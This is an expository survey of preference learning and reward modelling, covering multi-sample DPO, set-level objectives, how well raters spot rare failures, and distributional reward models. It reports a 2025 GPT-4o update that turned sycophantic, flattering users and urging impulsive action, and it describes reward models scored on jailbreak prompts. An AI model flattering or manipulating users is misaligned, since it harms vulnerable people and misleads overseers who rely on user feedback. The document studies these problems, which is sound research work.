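Some faults exist only across multiple outputs. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) gives the example of an image generator that nearly always draws men when asked for a "doctor", although no single picture is wrong.

The main text-model work on this idea is by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. They start from a preference model in which whole sets have scores:

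P(set G is preferred to set H) = σ(r(x, G) − r(x, H))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so this is the Bradley-Terry model with sets in place of outputs. As in DPO, they then rewrite the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities. For a single output, DPO's implicit reward is β × ρ(y), where ρ(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) records how far training has raised that output's probability. The outputs in a set are independent draws, so the set's probability is the product of theirs. Wang and colleagues take the geometric mean of that product to remove the effect of set size, which makes the set's score the average of its members' implicit rewards. With G the preferred set, the loss for multi-sample DPO (mDPO) is

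−log σ(β × [average of ρ over G − average of ρ over H])

With one output per set, this is ordinary DPO. They do the same for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser in order to reduce overfitting. The multi-sample version (mIPO) has the loss

(average of ρ over G − average of ρ over H − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the target gap. A handful of outputs gives only a noisy estimate of each average, and squaring a noisy quantity makes it too large on average. For mIPO, the researchers correct this exactly by subtracting each set's sample variance of ρ divided by the set size. The subtraction removes sampling error and does not penalise policy spread. The mDPO loss has no such simple correction, so it is biased for small sets.

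In their first experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3-8B for a random whole number in a given range. Before training, the model strongly favoured 7. They built about 3,000 pairs of sets of numbers, in which the preferred set came from a uniform distribution and the rejected one did not. Across 100 test prompts, the model trained with mIPO spread its answers more evenly than the one trained with IPO on 95%, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. Ordinary DPO and IPO also helped, beating a model fine-tuned without preferences on 99% and 98% of prompts respectively.

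The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and portraits of people in 50 occupations, ten of them held back for testing. Each preferred set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the rejected images came from the unmodified model. The researchers measured diversity as the probability that two random images fall into different categories, which can reach 0.5 for gender and about 0.67 for race. Gender diversity rose from 0.110 to 0.283 with DPO and 0.353 with mDPO, while race diversity rose from 0.124 to 0.447 with DPO and 0.516 with mDPO. Simply fine-tuning on the balanced images gave 0.318 for gender and 0.454 for race, so most of the improvement came from the balanced images.

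The fiction experiment used more than 8,000 story prompts. The preferred stories came from Llama 3-8B with instructions to write in five different genres, and the rejected ones came from the older Llama 2-7B without genre instructions. KL divergence measured how far each trained model's mix of genres was from an even split. With sets of five, it fell from 0.170 under DPO to 0.142 under mDPO, and from 0.125 under IPO to 0.050 under mIPO. Quality, as judged by GPT-4o on a 14-point scale, rose from 10.57 under DPO to 11.48 under mDPO, and from 10.62 under IPO to 10.81 under mIPO.

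The last experiment was about ordinary quality. Wang and colleagues took responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion one, and labelled the larger model's responses as better without checking. Many of these labels are wrong for single pairs, because the larger model is better only on average. Comparing sets of responses reduces the errors. If the larger model's response were better in 60% of pairs and quality followed a bell curve, its average over five responses would be better 71% of the time. As expected, training on sets of two or three beat training on single responses. But when GPT-4o labelled the pairs and sets, to simulate clean labels, sets had no advantage beyond a slight gain for sets of two. On this task, sets helped by averaging out bad labels, which is not evidence that they convey anything about spread.

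### One terrible output in a set

A random set of five outputs has about a 0.5% chance of containing a 1-in-1,000 failure, and a set would need 693 outputs for an even chance. Li and colleagues had this problem with images. Their generator drew 6 women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers, so random sampling almost never produced a balanced set. They therefore built the winning sets from prompts such as "female engineer". A developer could add failures to sets in the same way, but then, as with enriched pairs, the sets would no longer show how often failures occur.

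Even when a failure appears in a set, the multi-sample losses give it no special weight. A set with four outputs that score 2 and one that scores −200 has an average of −38.4, the same as a set of five outputs that each score −38.4. A rater who thought one severe failure was much worse than five poor answers could not express this through an average. Averaging also doesn't change which policy is best, because the expected average score of a random set is the policy's mean score. In training, each output in a losing set of five gets a fifth of the downward push it would get as the loser of an ordinary pair, whether it is the severe failure or a harmless output. The harmless outputs recover what they lose only if they also appear in winning sets.

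Raters who judge sets of outputs by their average will usually prefer Steady to Risky, which has a lower mean, only if the sets are very large. With sets of five, 95% of the time Risky's set contains no disaster and wins. Steady wins more than half of the comparisons only once each set holds at least 69 outputs.

A model can still learn balance from averages. In the random-number data, the rejected sets contained too many of certain numbers, so raising the average for preferred sets and lowering it for rejected ones moved probability away from those numbers. This works because the imbalance appears in every small set, unlike a rare failure.

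Other set methods can be even less sensitive to the worst member. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) defines a set's strength as the sum of e^(score) over its members, so the best outputs contribute most. Using the true scores of Steady and Risky outputs, a Risky set with four good answers and one disaster would still beat a set of five Steady answers 69% of the time, and a worse disaster would not change that figure. A weighted version gives more influence to outputs far from the average score, which would include a disaster. But it needs a reward score for each output in advance, and it splits one pool of responses into accepted and rejected sets instead of comparing two policies.

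A set-level objective can penalise a bad worst output if its designer chooses a different formula, such as scoring each set by its worst output. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced set reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on scores for whole sets. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models in *Poly-EPO*. They require a set score for which no fixed score on single outputs would give the same expected value for every policy. The worst output's score meets this requirement, but the average score does not. When sets of five are scored by their worst output, Steady's expected score is 1 and Risky's is −7.9.

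Orney and colleagues' method can also identify the output responsible. With eight outputs, for example, it forms all 70 possible sets of four and credits each output with the average amount by which its sets score above or below the average set. If one output scores −200 and the rest score 2, scoring each set by its worst member gives the bad output a credit of −101 and each of the others about +14. Scoring each set by its average gives credits of −25 and about +4.

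The paper itself uses a different objective, the average reward multiplied by diversity, to make models try more approaches to hard problems. Other recent work has similar aims. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) lists methods whose rewards depend on a group of outputs, including GAPO, DSDR, SetPO and TTRL. Their developers evaluated them on diversity, on accuracy, or on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which can be high even when a policy's worst outputs are terrible.

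### Whether people can judge sets

Wang and colleagues labelled sets for training by building the winning sets to be better, assuming that they were, or asking GPT-4o, so no person compared the sets. Li and colleagues considered human-made training sets too expensive, but they had people judge sets of five images when they evaluated the trained model. These judges generally found it fairer.

In studies of diversity, people have judged sets of outputs. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people, who took an average of 32 seconds on the final version of the task. In a pilot with known answers, annotators said which of two sets of images was more diverse. Without being told what kind of diversity to look for, they were right 30.0% of the time with sets of four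 and 26.7% with sets of eight. Naming the attribute, such as the material of a chair, raised this to 82.5% and 53.3%. When they were asked to count the variants before answering, accuracy on sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

Raters have similar difficulties with sets of text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that crowd workers gave sets of poor-quality responses low diversity ratings even when the responses were varied, and found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once. Two later studies stayed within that limit. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) had two annotators judge sets of ten online comments, and *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) had people compare sets of four responses on 18 prompts.

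These studies covered properties such as diversity, fairness and quality, so they are only indirect evidence about failures. They suggest that a rater comparing two sets of eight medical answers would need to be asked a specific question, such as how many of the answers could hurt someone. But counting harmful answers means judging each one separately, so the developer may as well keep those individual judgements. Set comparisons are more useful for faults that only show up across several outputs, such as the slightly warmer tone of reference letters for men.

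### Described policies

A developer can tell raters how often a policy fails instead of waiting for a failure to appear in the outputs they compare. For example, a rater might read that one policy always gives the same adequate answer, while another gives a slightly better answer 999 times in 1,000 and a dangerous one otherwise, and then choose which policy to release. The rater is then choosing between lotteries, as in expected-utility theory.

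It could also take far fewer answers than the 100,000-label chain of intermediate outputs. The developer varies the failure rate until the rater is indifferent, and that rate determines the disaster's score. If the rate lies between once in 10 uses and once in a million, four consistent choices narrow it to within a factor of about two. The rates in the questions can be hypothetical, so the developer needs the policy's real failure rate only to calculate the mean or CVaR.

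A developer can only describe failures that somebody has already found, so this design depends on the other designs for finding them. One example also has to represent a whole class of failures, and a vivid example may make the class seem worse than it is. People also weigh rare events differently when they read a probability than when they experience the events.

Whitfill and Slocum's payment experiment is only partial evidence that people could answer questions about described policies, because its labellers put a price on replacing one answer and did not also have to weigh a small probability. A developer could test whether raters take the probability into account by asking the same question twice, with the failure occurring once in 100 uses and then once in 100,000. If most raters gave the same answer both times for a wide range of failures, they would probably be responding to the example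 and ignoring the rate.

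## What raters notice and what they miss

A label helps capture a failure only if the rater notices it. Missed failures seriously distort the learned scores because they make the labels inconsistent, and the Bradley-Terry model fits inconsistent labels by giving the two outputs similar scores.

Suppose raters notice a kind of failure half the time, and always reject it when they do. When they miss it, it looks like a good answer and wins 60% of its comparisons. It therefore wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of comparisons overall, so the fitted reward model scores it log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 points below an ordinary output. The gap would be the same whether the failure's true value were −10 or −200. With β = 1, the ideal policy would cut the odds of producing the failure by a factor of only 2.3.

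The gap would rise to 2.8 if raters caught 90% of these failures, and to 5.1 if they caught 99%. If they caught fewer than one in six, the failure would win most of its comparisons and training would make it more common. A failure's score therefore depends on how easily raters spot it, so a developer can use the score to judge harm only if raters spot serious failures more easily than minor ones.

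### Errors that barely affect ratings

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which errors affect people's overall ratings. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to explanations, some written by four language models and some by people. Crowd workers marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error, including harmful content, factual mistakes, bad grammar and refusal of a reasonable request. Different crowd workers rated the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating.

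Refusals lowered overall ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did errors in repeating information from the prompt. Anyone can spot a refusal at a glance, whereas checking facts takes work. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). If people rate medical answers in the same way, refusing to discuss ibuprofen could lower a policy's rating more than giving a wrong answer about it.

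Four of the ten error types, including harmful content, had no measurable effect on ratings. This does not show that raters are indifferent to harm, because each of these types occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, or at most eight of the 900. The researchers used lasso regression, a method that sets a weight to exactly zero unless the evidence for it passes a threshold. In the usual form of the method, with their setting of 0.01 and ignoring overlap between error types, an error found in a fraction p of outputs gets a weight only if

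p × (1 − p) × (drop in rating) > 0.01

To get a nonzero weight, an error in 0.5% of outputs would have to lower the rating by more than 2 points. An error in just two outputs would have to lower it by 4.5 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5, so the weight would have been zero even if both outputs were harmful and raters had given them the lowest mark.

The experiment also does not show whether ratings fall in proportion to harm. Crowd workers marked each error as present or absent, so a wrong publication date and a wrong dose would each count as one factual error.

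### Confident and long answers

Some features of a text make it seem more accurate than it is. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or hesitantly, or in complex or simple language. Crowd workers rated 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed the most in assertive outputs.

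Crowd workers wrongly reported more factual errors in hesitant outputs than in outputs written without special instructions. The researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. They acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Even so, a developer who trained a model on the crowd workers' judgements would risk teaching it to sound confident instead of being right.

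Raters also favour long answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses from PRISM, the dataset that contains the question about South Africa's president. The 1,396 participants first said how much they valued qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety, then rated several models' answers to their own prompts on a 100-point scale. The researchers measured text features that stood in for these qualities, such as cautionary phrases for safety, and features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language.

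Features that the survey never mentioned explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the ones it did. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher, and an answer with one standard deviation more refusal language scored 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

Participants may still have considered safety. Cautionary phrases were also unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was, so they are a poor measure of perceived safety. When the researchers used other participants' impressions of each model instead, people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. Raters seem to reward the qualities they perceive, but they also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

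The effect of length is small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers in a conversation. Length would not make raters prefer an obviously dangerous answer, but it could easily change which of two answers they prefer when they miss the errors in both.

Forecasting tournaments allow a more direct check, because events eventually show which forecasts were good. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 5,190 written explanations of geopolitical forecasts. Other forecasters had rated each explanation using a rubric of good forecasting practice, without seeing the forecast probability. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecasts' accuracy but 0.62 with the explanations' length (the square root of the word count), although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy.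 In an analysis of all the explanations' features together, extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of a bad forecast, yet it had almost no effect on ratings.

Luck limits how well anything can predict the accuracy of a single forecast, but an automated method did better than the human raters. GPT-4o scored each explanation for 60 reasoning patterns, and a weighted total of these scores had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. The comparison is not quite fair to the human raters, because the researchers had chosen the weights to predict accuracy in earlier seasons. In a second dataset, human ratings did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.16 for the automated score.

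The automated score was also better at finding the worst forecasts in the first dataset. Karvetski and colleagues divided the forecasts into nine equal groups, once by human rating and once by automated score, and compared each group's errors with those of the crowd's median forecast. The group with the lowest human ratings was worse than the crowd by 0.10 on the Brier score, which measures squared error. The group with the lowest automated scores was worse by 0.18.

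Human ratings tracked a forecaster's accuracy more closely when the researchers averaged them over at least ten of that forecaster's explanations, with a correlation of 0.40. By analogy, ratings that are poor guides to single outputs might still rank policies fairly well on average quality. Averaging helps less with tail measures, because they depend on judging the few worst outputs correctly.

### Rare events, described and sampled

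Anyone who judges a whole policy also has to estimate how often it fails, and that estimate depends on how they learn about the risk. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between gambles for small amounts of money. Four of the six choices included a sure outcome. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half pressed buttons to see sample outcomes from each gamble, as many times as they liked, before choosing one to play.

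| Sure outcome | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 resembles the one between Steady and Risky. Most students who read the odds avoided the gamble, while most who sampled its outcomes took it. Across the six problems, students who sampled acted as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warranted, while those who read the odds acted as if rare outcomes mattered more. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

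Small samples explain much of this effect. Students typically drew about 15 outcomes per problem, so many of them rarely or never saw the unlikely outcome. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that small samples explain almost all of the gap. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. It predicted most of the students' choices when Fox and Hadar replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. In their own experiment, 46 students' estimates of the probabilities closely matched what they had sampled.

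Later work mostly supports the importance of sample size, but suggests it isn't the only cause of the gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained in experiments that nearly eliminated sampling error. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) tested four possible causes and found that only the under-representation of rare events had a significant effect on its own. Participants generally gave rare events too much weight even after learning about them from samples. The gap may not require rare events, since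 *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found that described and sampled choices differed even when the gamble's two outcomes were equally likely.

There is strong evidence that people overweight small probabilities they read about, but researchers disagree about why. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) found similar patterns when people valued sure payments presented like gambles, such as 10% of $25, and concluded that much of the behaviour comes from mistakes with complicated options. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (Banki and colleagues, 2025) responded that the result came from the 75%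 of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea disputes that analysis. *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) argues that the data support probability weighting, with complexity as part of the explanation.

The gap matters little for ordinary preference labels, because a rater comparing two outputs does not need to know how often either would occur. It matters more when people judge a whole policy, such as when testers chat with a new model or users try one for a week. Sampling error is likely to be the main problem in these cases. The rare outcomes in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, but a policy might fail only once in 1,000 outputs. A tester who read 20 outputs would then have a 98% chance of seeing no failures. The students also saw every outcome as a number on a screen, whereas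 a tester who does not recognise a failure will count it as a good answer.

A single bad experience can have the opposite effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) discusses the "hot-stove effect", in which someone avoids an option after one extremely bad outcome, as if they overestimated its frequency. A tester who happened to see a frightening answer early on might reject the safer of two policies.

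Overweighting is a more direct problem for described policies because it distorts the disaster's score. If a rater is indifferent between Steady and Risky at a stated failure rate of 1%, the lottery formula puts the disaster at 2 − 1/0.01 = −98. But if that rater treats 1% as 3%, the disaster's value to them is only about −31. A developer could estimate the distortion by asking the same rater about gambles with known stakes. The order of information may matter too. Hertwig and Wulff report that warnings influence people more at the start of a decision than after a run of safe experiences, so every rater should see the failure rate and the sample outputs in the same order.

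### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

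Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and none of the company's deployment evaluations measured it. Given the positive results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, which it later described as the wrong call.

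Larger samples would probably not have helped, because a general tendency to agree with people appears in many answers, and even a small test should contain plenty of examples. The problem is that the users rating the answers are also the ones being flattered. More thumbs-up ratings would have measured their approval more precisely without showing what they approved of.

The A/B tests compared whole policies, but they measured which model users liked, and users may like a model that is bad for them. In its first statement about the update, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

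A widespread tendency can also create tail risk if its effects vary between users. Excessive praise for an essay does little harm, but the same agreeableness could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. A small A/B test would include few people in crisis, and those few might still approve of the answers.

OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

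### Helping raters find errors

An error checklist makes raters consider problems that they might skip when giving an overall score, but their general impression of an output can still affect their answers. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing some outputs alongside the wrong prompt, which makes an output irrelevant but doesn't make its facts any less true. Raters reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these outputs, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters could reduce the problem.

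Specific questions are probably better than broad ones. In the PRISM data, the importance that participants gave to broad qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but people whose comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. In the image-diversity study described earlier, annotators were also far more accurate when the question named the attribute to look for. So "Could following this advice injure someone?" is probably a better question than "Is this response safe?"

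Asking about harm separately also keeps good writing from offsetting dangerous advice in a single score, and developers can use the answers as separate labels in training. But the question is useful only if raters see enough harmful outputs. Hosking and colleagues asked about harm in their first experiment and dropped the question from the second because harmful outputs were so rare. A developer would do better to ask it about pairs enriched for harmful outputs.

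Expert raters can make poor overall judgements even if they know more than other raters. In the main forecasting study, the raters had already made forecasts on the same questions and had a rubric to follow, yet the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.33. At OpenAI, expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company gave more weight to users' reactions. Experts are likely to be most useful when they have time to check individual claims and when their objections can delay a release.

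Software can do some of the searching for failures. The forecasting study suggests having a language model check each output for a long list of specific faults and a person examine the outputs it flags. Contractors in the injury experiment also found failures faster with a tool that suggested word changes. But a language model that criticises outputs could introduce new errors. Raters who trust assertive answers may also trust assertive criticism, and a model trained on human judgements may miss what people miss.

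Developers can test any of these remedies by planting known failures among the outputs. Hosking and colleagues used the outputs with mismatched prompts as an attention check, and raters scored them below the other output in the pair over 97% of the time, but a wrong dose would be much harder to spot. If the planted failures ranged from trivial to severe, developers could see whether raters are more likely to notice serious errors and whether they mark them down further.

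The detection rate can also help correct an estimate of how often a policy fails. If raters catch 40 of 100 planted failures and correctly identify 20 failures in an ordinary sample, that sample probably contains about 50. This assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, which is doubtful because developers can only plant known kinds of failure.

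## Fitting a reward model that predicts a distribution

A standard reward model returns one score for each output, so it cannot show that raters disagreed about an output or that the training labels barely covered it. Some reward models return a distribution of scores instead. Each distribution describes a single output, not the policy that produced it, so it does not directly measure variance or tail risk in the policy's behaviour.

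There are four main families.

| Family | Prediction for one output | Training loss | What the spread estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | A mean and a standard deviation | −log of the probability that a draw for the winner exceeds a draw for the loser | Rater disagreement |
| Categorical | A probability for each of several quality levels | The same, summed over pairs of levels | Rater disagreement |
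| Quantile regression | A list of quantiles | A lopsided absolute error against a numerical score | Rater disagreement, plus anything else in the scores that the model cannot predict |
| Ensemble | The mean and standard deviation of several models' scores | The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for each model | Model uncertainty |

The last column does not include policy spread. These reward models describe each sample more fully, but the developer still has to sample the policy to measure its spread.

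### How an ordinary reward model merges disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an output as u(a, z), where a is the output and z is the hidden context, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. An ordinary reward model receives only a, so it merges the values for every z into one score. The resulting score ranks outputs by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

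This is because, at the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction for regularisation. Predicted wins rise with the score, so outputs that win more often get higher scores.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C. 51 raters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other 49 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. A has the highest average value, 5.1 compared with 1 for B, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A wins only 51% of its comparisons, while B wins 74.5% because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore ranks B first.

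The ranking matches average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output. It can differ when people disagree more about some outputs than others, which is likely for the outputs that matter most to safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

They also express the Borda count as an average of percentiles across raters, where an output's percentile is the share of the pool that the rater likes less. An answer worth −200 to someone and one worth −10 both end up near zero if that person prefers almost everything else. This flattening harms the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but the researchers point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

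### Two ways to estimate disagreement

Distributional preference learning uses the same pairwise labels but fits a distribution for each output. In the mean-and-variance version, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The model treats a comparison as one draw from each output's bell curve, with the higher draw winning:

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the recorded winner. A 60–40 split fits a gap of 0.25 between the means when the square root in the formula equals 1, or a gap of 2.5 when it equals 10. In principle, the model can therefore distinguish mild preferences from strong but conflicting ones.

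The categorical version has a fixed list of quality levels and predicts a probability for each. The probability that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A's level is higher, with ties counting as half. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can represent divided raters, such as when 60% find an answer good and 40% find it terrible. But the loss uses only the order of the levels. Changing the lowest level's value from 1 to −200 would leave every prediction the same, so the model cannot show how bad the bottom level is.

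Papers interpret the width of these distributions differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a categorical model and treats the variance of its output as a measure of the model's confidence. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that the distributions can stay wide even with infinite data. On their reading, a wide distribution is a reason to find out why people disagree.

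### Conflicting labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers combined the two halves and left the instruction out of the reward model's input, which made it hidden context.

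They then used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. One prompt, for example, asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and the harmful response supplies it. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model matches the human labels on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

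| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
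| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring by the mean made the distributional models slightly worse than the standard one on jailbreaks. The improvement came from scoring by the 1% quantile, which for a bell curve is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose the stop-sign article has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while the refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The refusal has the higher 1% quantile, at about −1.2 compared with −3.7 for the article, even though its mean is lower.

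The models also detected the conflict in the combined dataset, where their r² was lower than on either set of labels alone. Here r² is the share of the variance in predicted values that comes from differences between outputs rather than disagreement about each output. The mean-and-variance model's r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

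This is good evidence that pairwise labels can carry information about disagreement, and that this information can help a reward model avoid some harmful answers. But the 1% quantile describes the predicted range of opinion about one response, not the worst 1% of a policy's outputs. The researchers also did not train a policy, so the jailbreak rate measures only the reward model's choices between prepared responses. Finally, the dataset contained a strong conflict for the models to detect. If nearly all raters overlook a wrong dose, the predicted distribution will be narrow and its low quantile will not reveal the error.

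### The scale that comparisons leave open

Labels alone cannot determine the size of the predicted standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove this for the mean-and-variance model, which is a version of one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c, then add a constant b to every mean. The probability that A beats B becomes

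Φ((cμ(A) + b − cμ(B) − b) / √(c²s(A)² + c²s(B)²))

The shift b cancels in the numerator, and the scale c cancels between the numerator and denominator, so every preference probability stays the same. Two answers with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 are indistinguishable from two answers with means of 0 and 100 and standard deviations of 50. Because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, b and c can also differ between prompts.

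Pairwise labels can still identify the relative variances of answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers A and B both have a mean reward of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 3. Raters compare each of them with a better answer and a worse one, which have means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1. A beats the better answer 24% of the time and the worse one 76% of the time, while B beats them 38% and 62% of the time. A different mean for B could not explain both differences, because changing it would raise or lower both win rates. B's win rates are closer to 50% because raters disagree more about it.

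Low quantiles also keep their order, because changing b and c stretches and shifts them all in the same way. A developer can therefore rank answers to one prompt by their 1% quantiles without knowing the scale, but cannot tell whether a given quantile is acceptable and cannot pool values from different prompts to calculate CVaR.

Even the relative variances depend on assuming that the two draws in a comparison are independent. They may not be, since the same rater judges both answers and might be generous or harsh towards both. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) allows such correlations and shows that, once the overall scale is fixed, the variances of score differences are identifiable but the full set of variances and covariances is not. For example, if each rater's mood added the same amount to their values for every answer, each answer's variance would rise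 but no comparison would change. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of older statistical work, describes similar limits on which covariances researchers can estimate.

### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also labelling single outputs. Each output gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and one for whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂. In practice, this sorts outputs into bad, normal and good.

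If a fraction q₁ of raters would pass an output at the lower threshold and a fraction q₂ at the higher one, the bell curve gives two equations:

(μ − τ₁) / s = Φ⁻¹(q₁)

(μ − τ₂) / s = Φ⁻¹(q₂)

Subtracting one from the other removes μ and leaves

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The mean is 1, because half of the raters put the answer above 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the threshold at 0 is about 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation is 1/1.28, or about 0.78.

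The developer can then estimate how many raters would find the answer much worse than the lower threshold. With these figures, about 6 raters in 100,000 would value it below −2. But if the first pass rate were 0.88 instead of 0.9, the standard deviation would be 0.85 and the estimate would be 21 in 100,000. An error of two percentage points in one pass rate therefore more than triples the estimate, even if opinion does follow a bell curve. To learn about severe harm, a developer would do better to set one of the thresholds at that level than to extrapolate from the middle of the distribution.

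In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the two thresholds were enough to recover both. The method outperformed the mean-and-variance model without thresholds even with 40% of the threshold labels corrupted.

They then trained reward models on four datasets that record several votes per pair, although in one of these the voters were ten reward models. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the better output the higher score. For 3-billion-parameter models tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the results on two of the datasets were:

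| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | With two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
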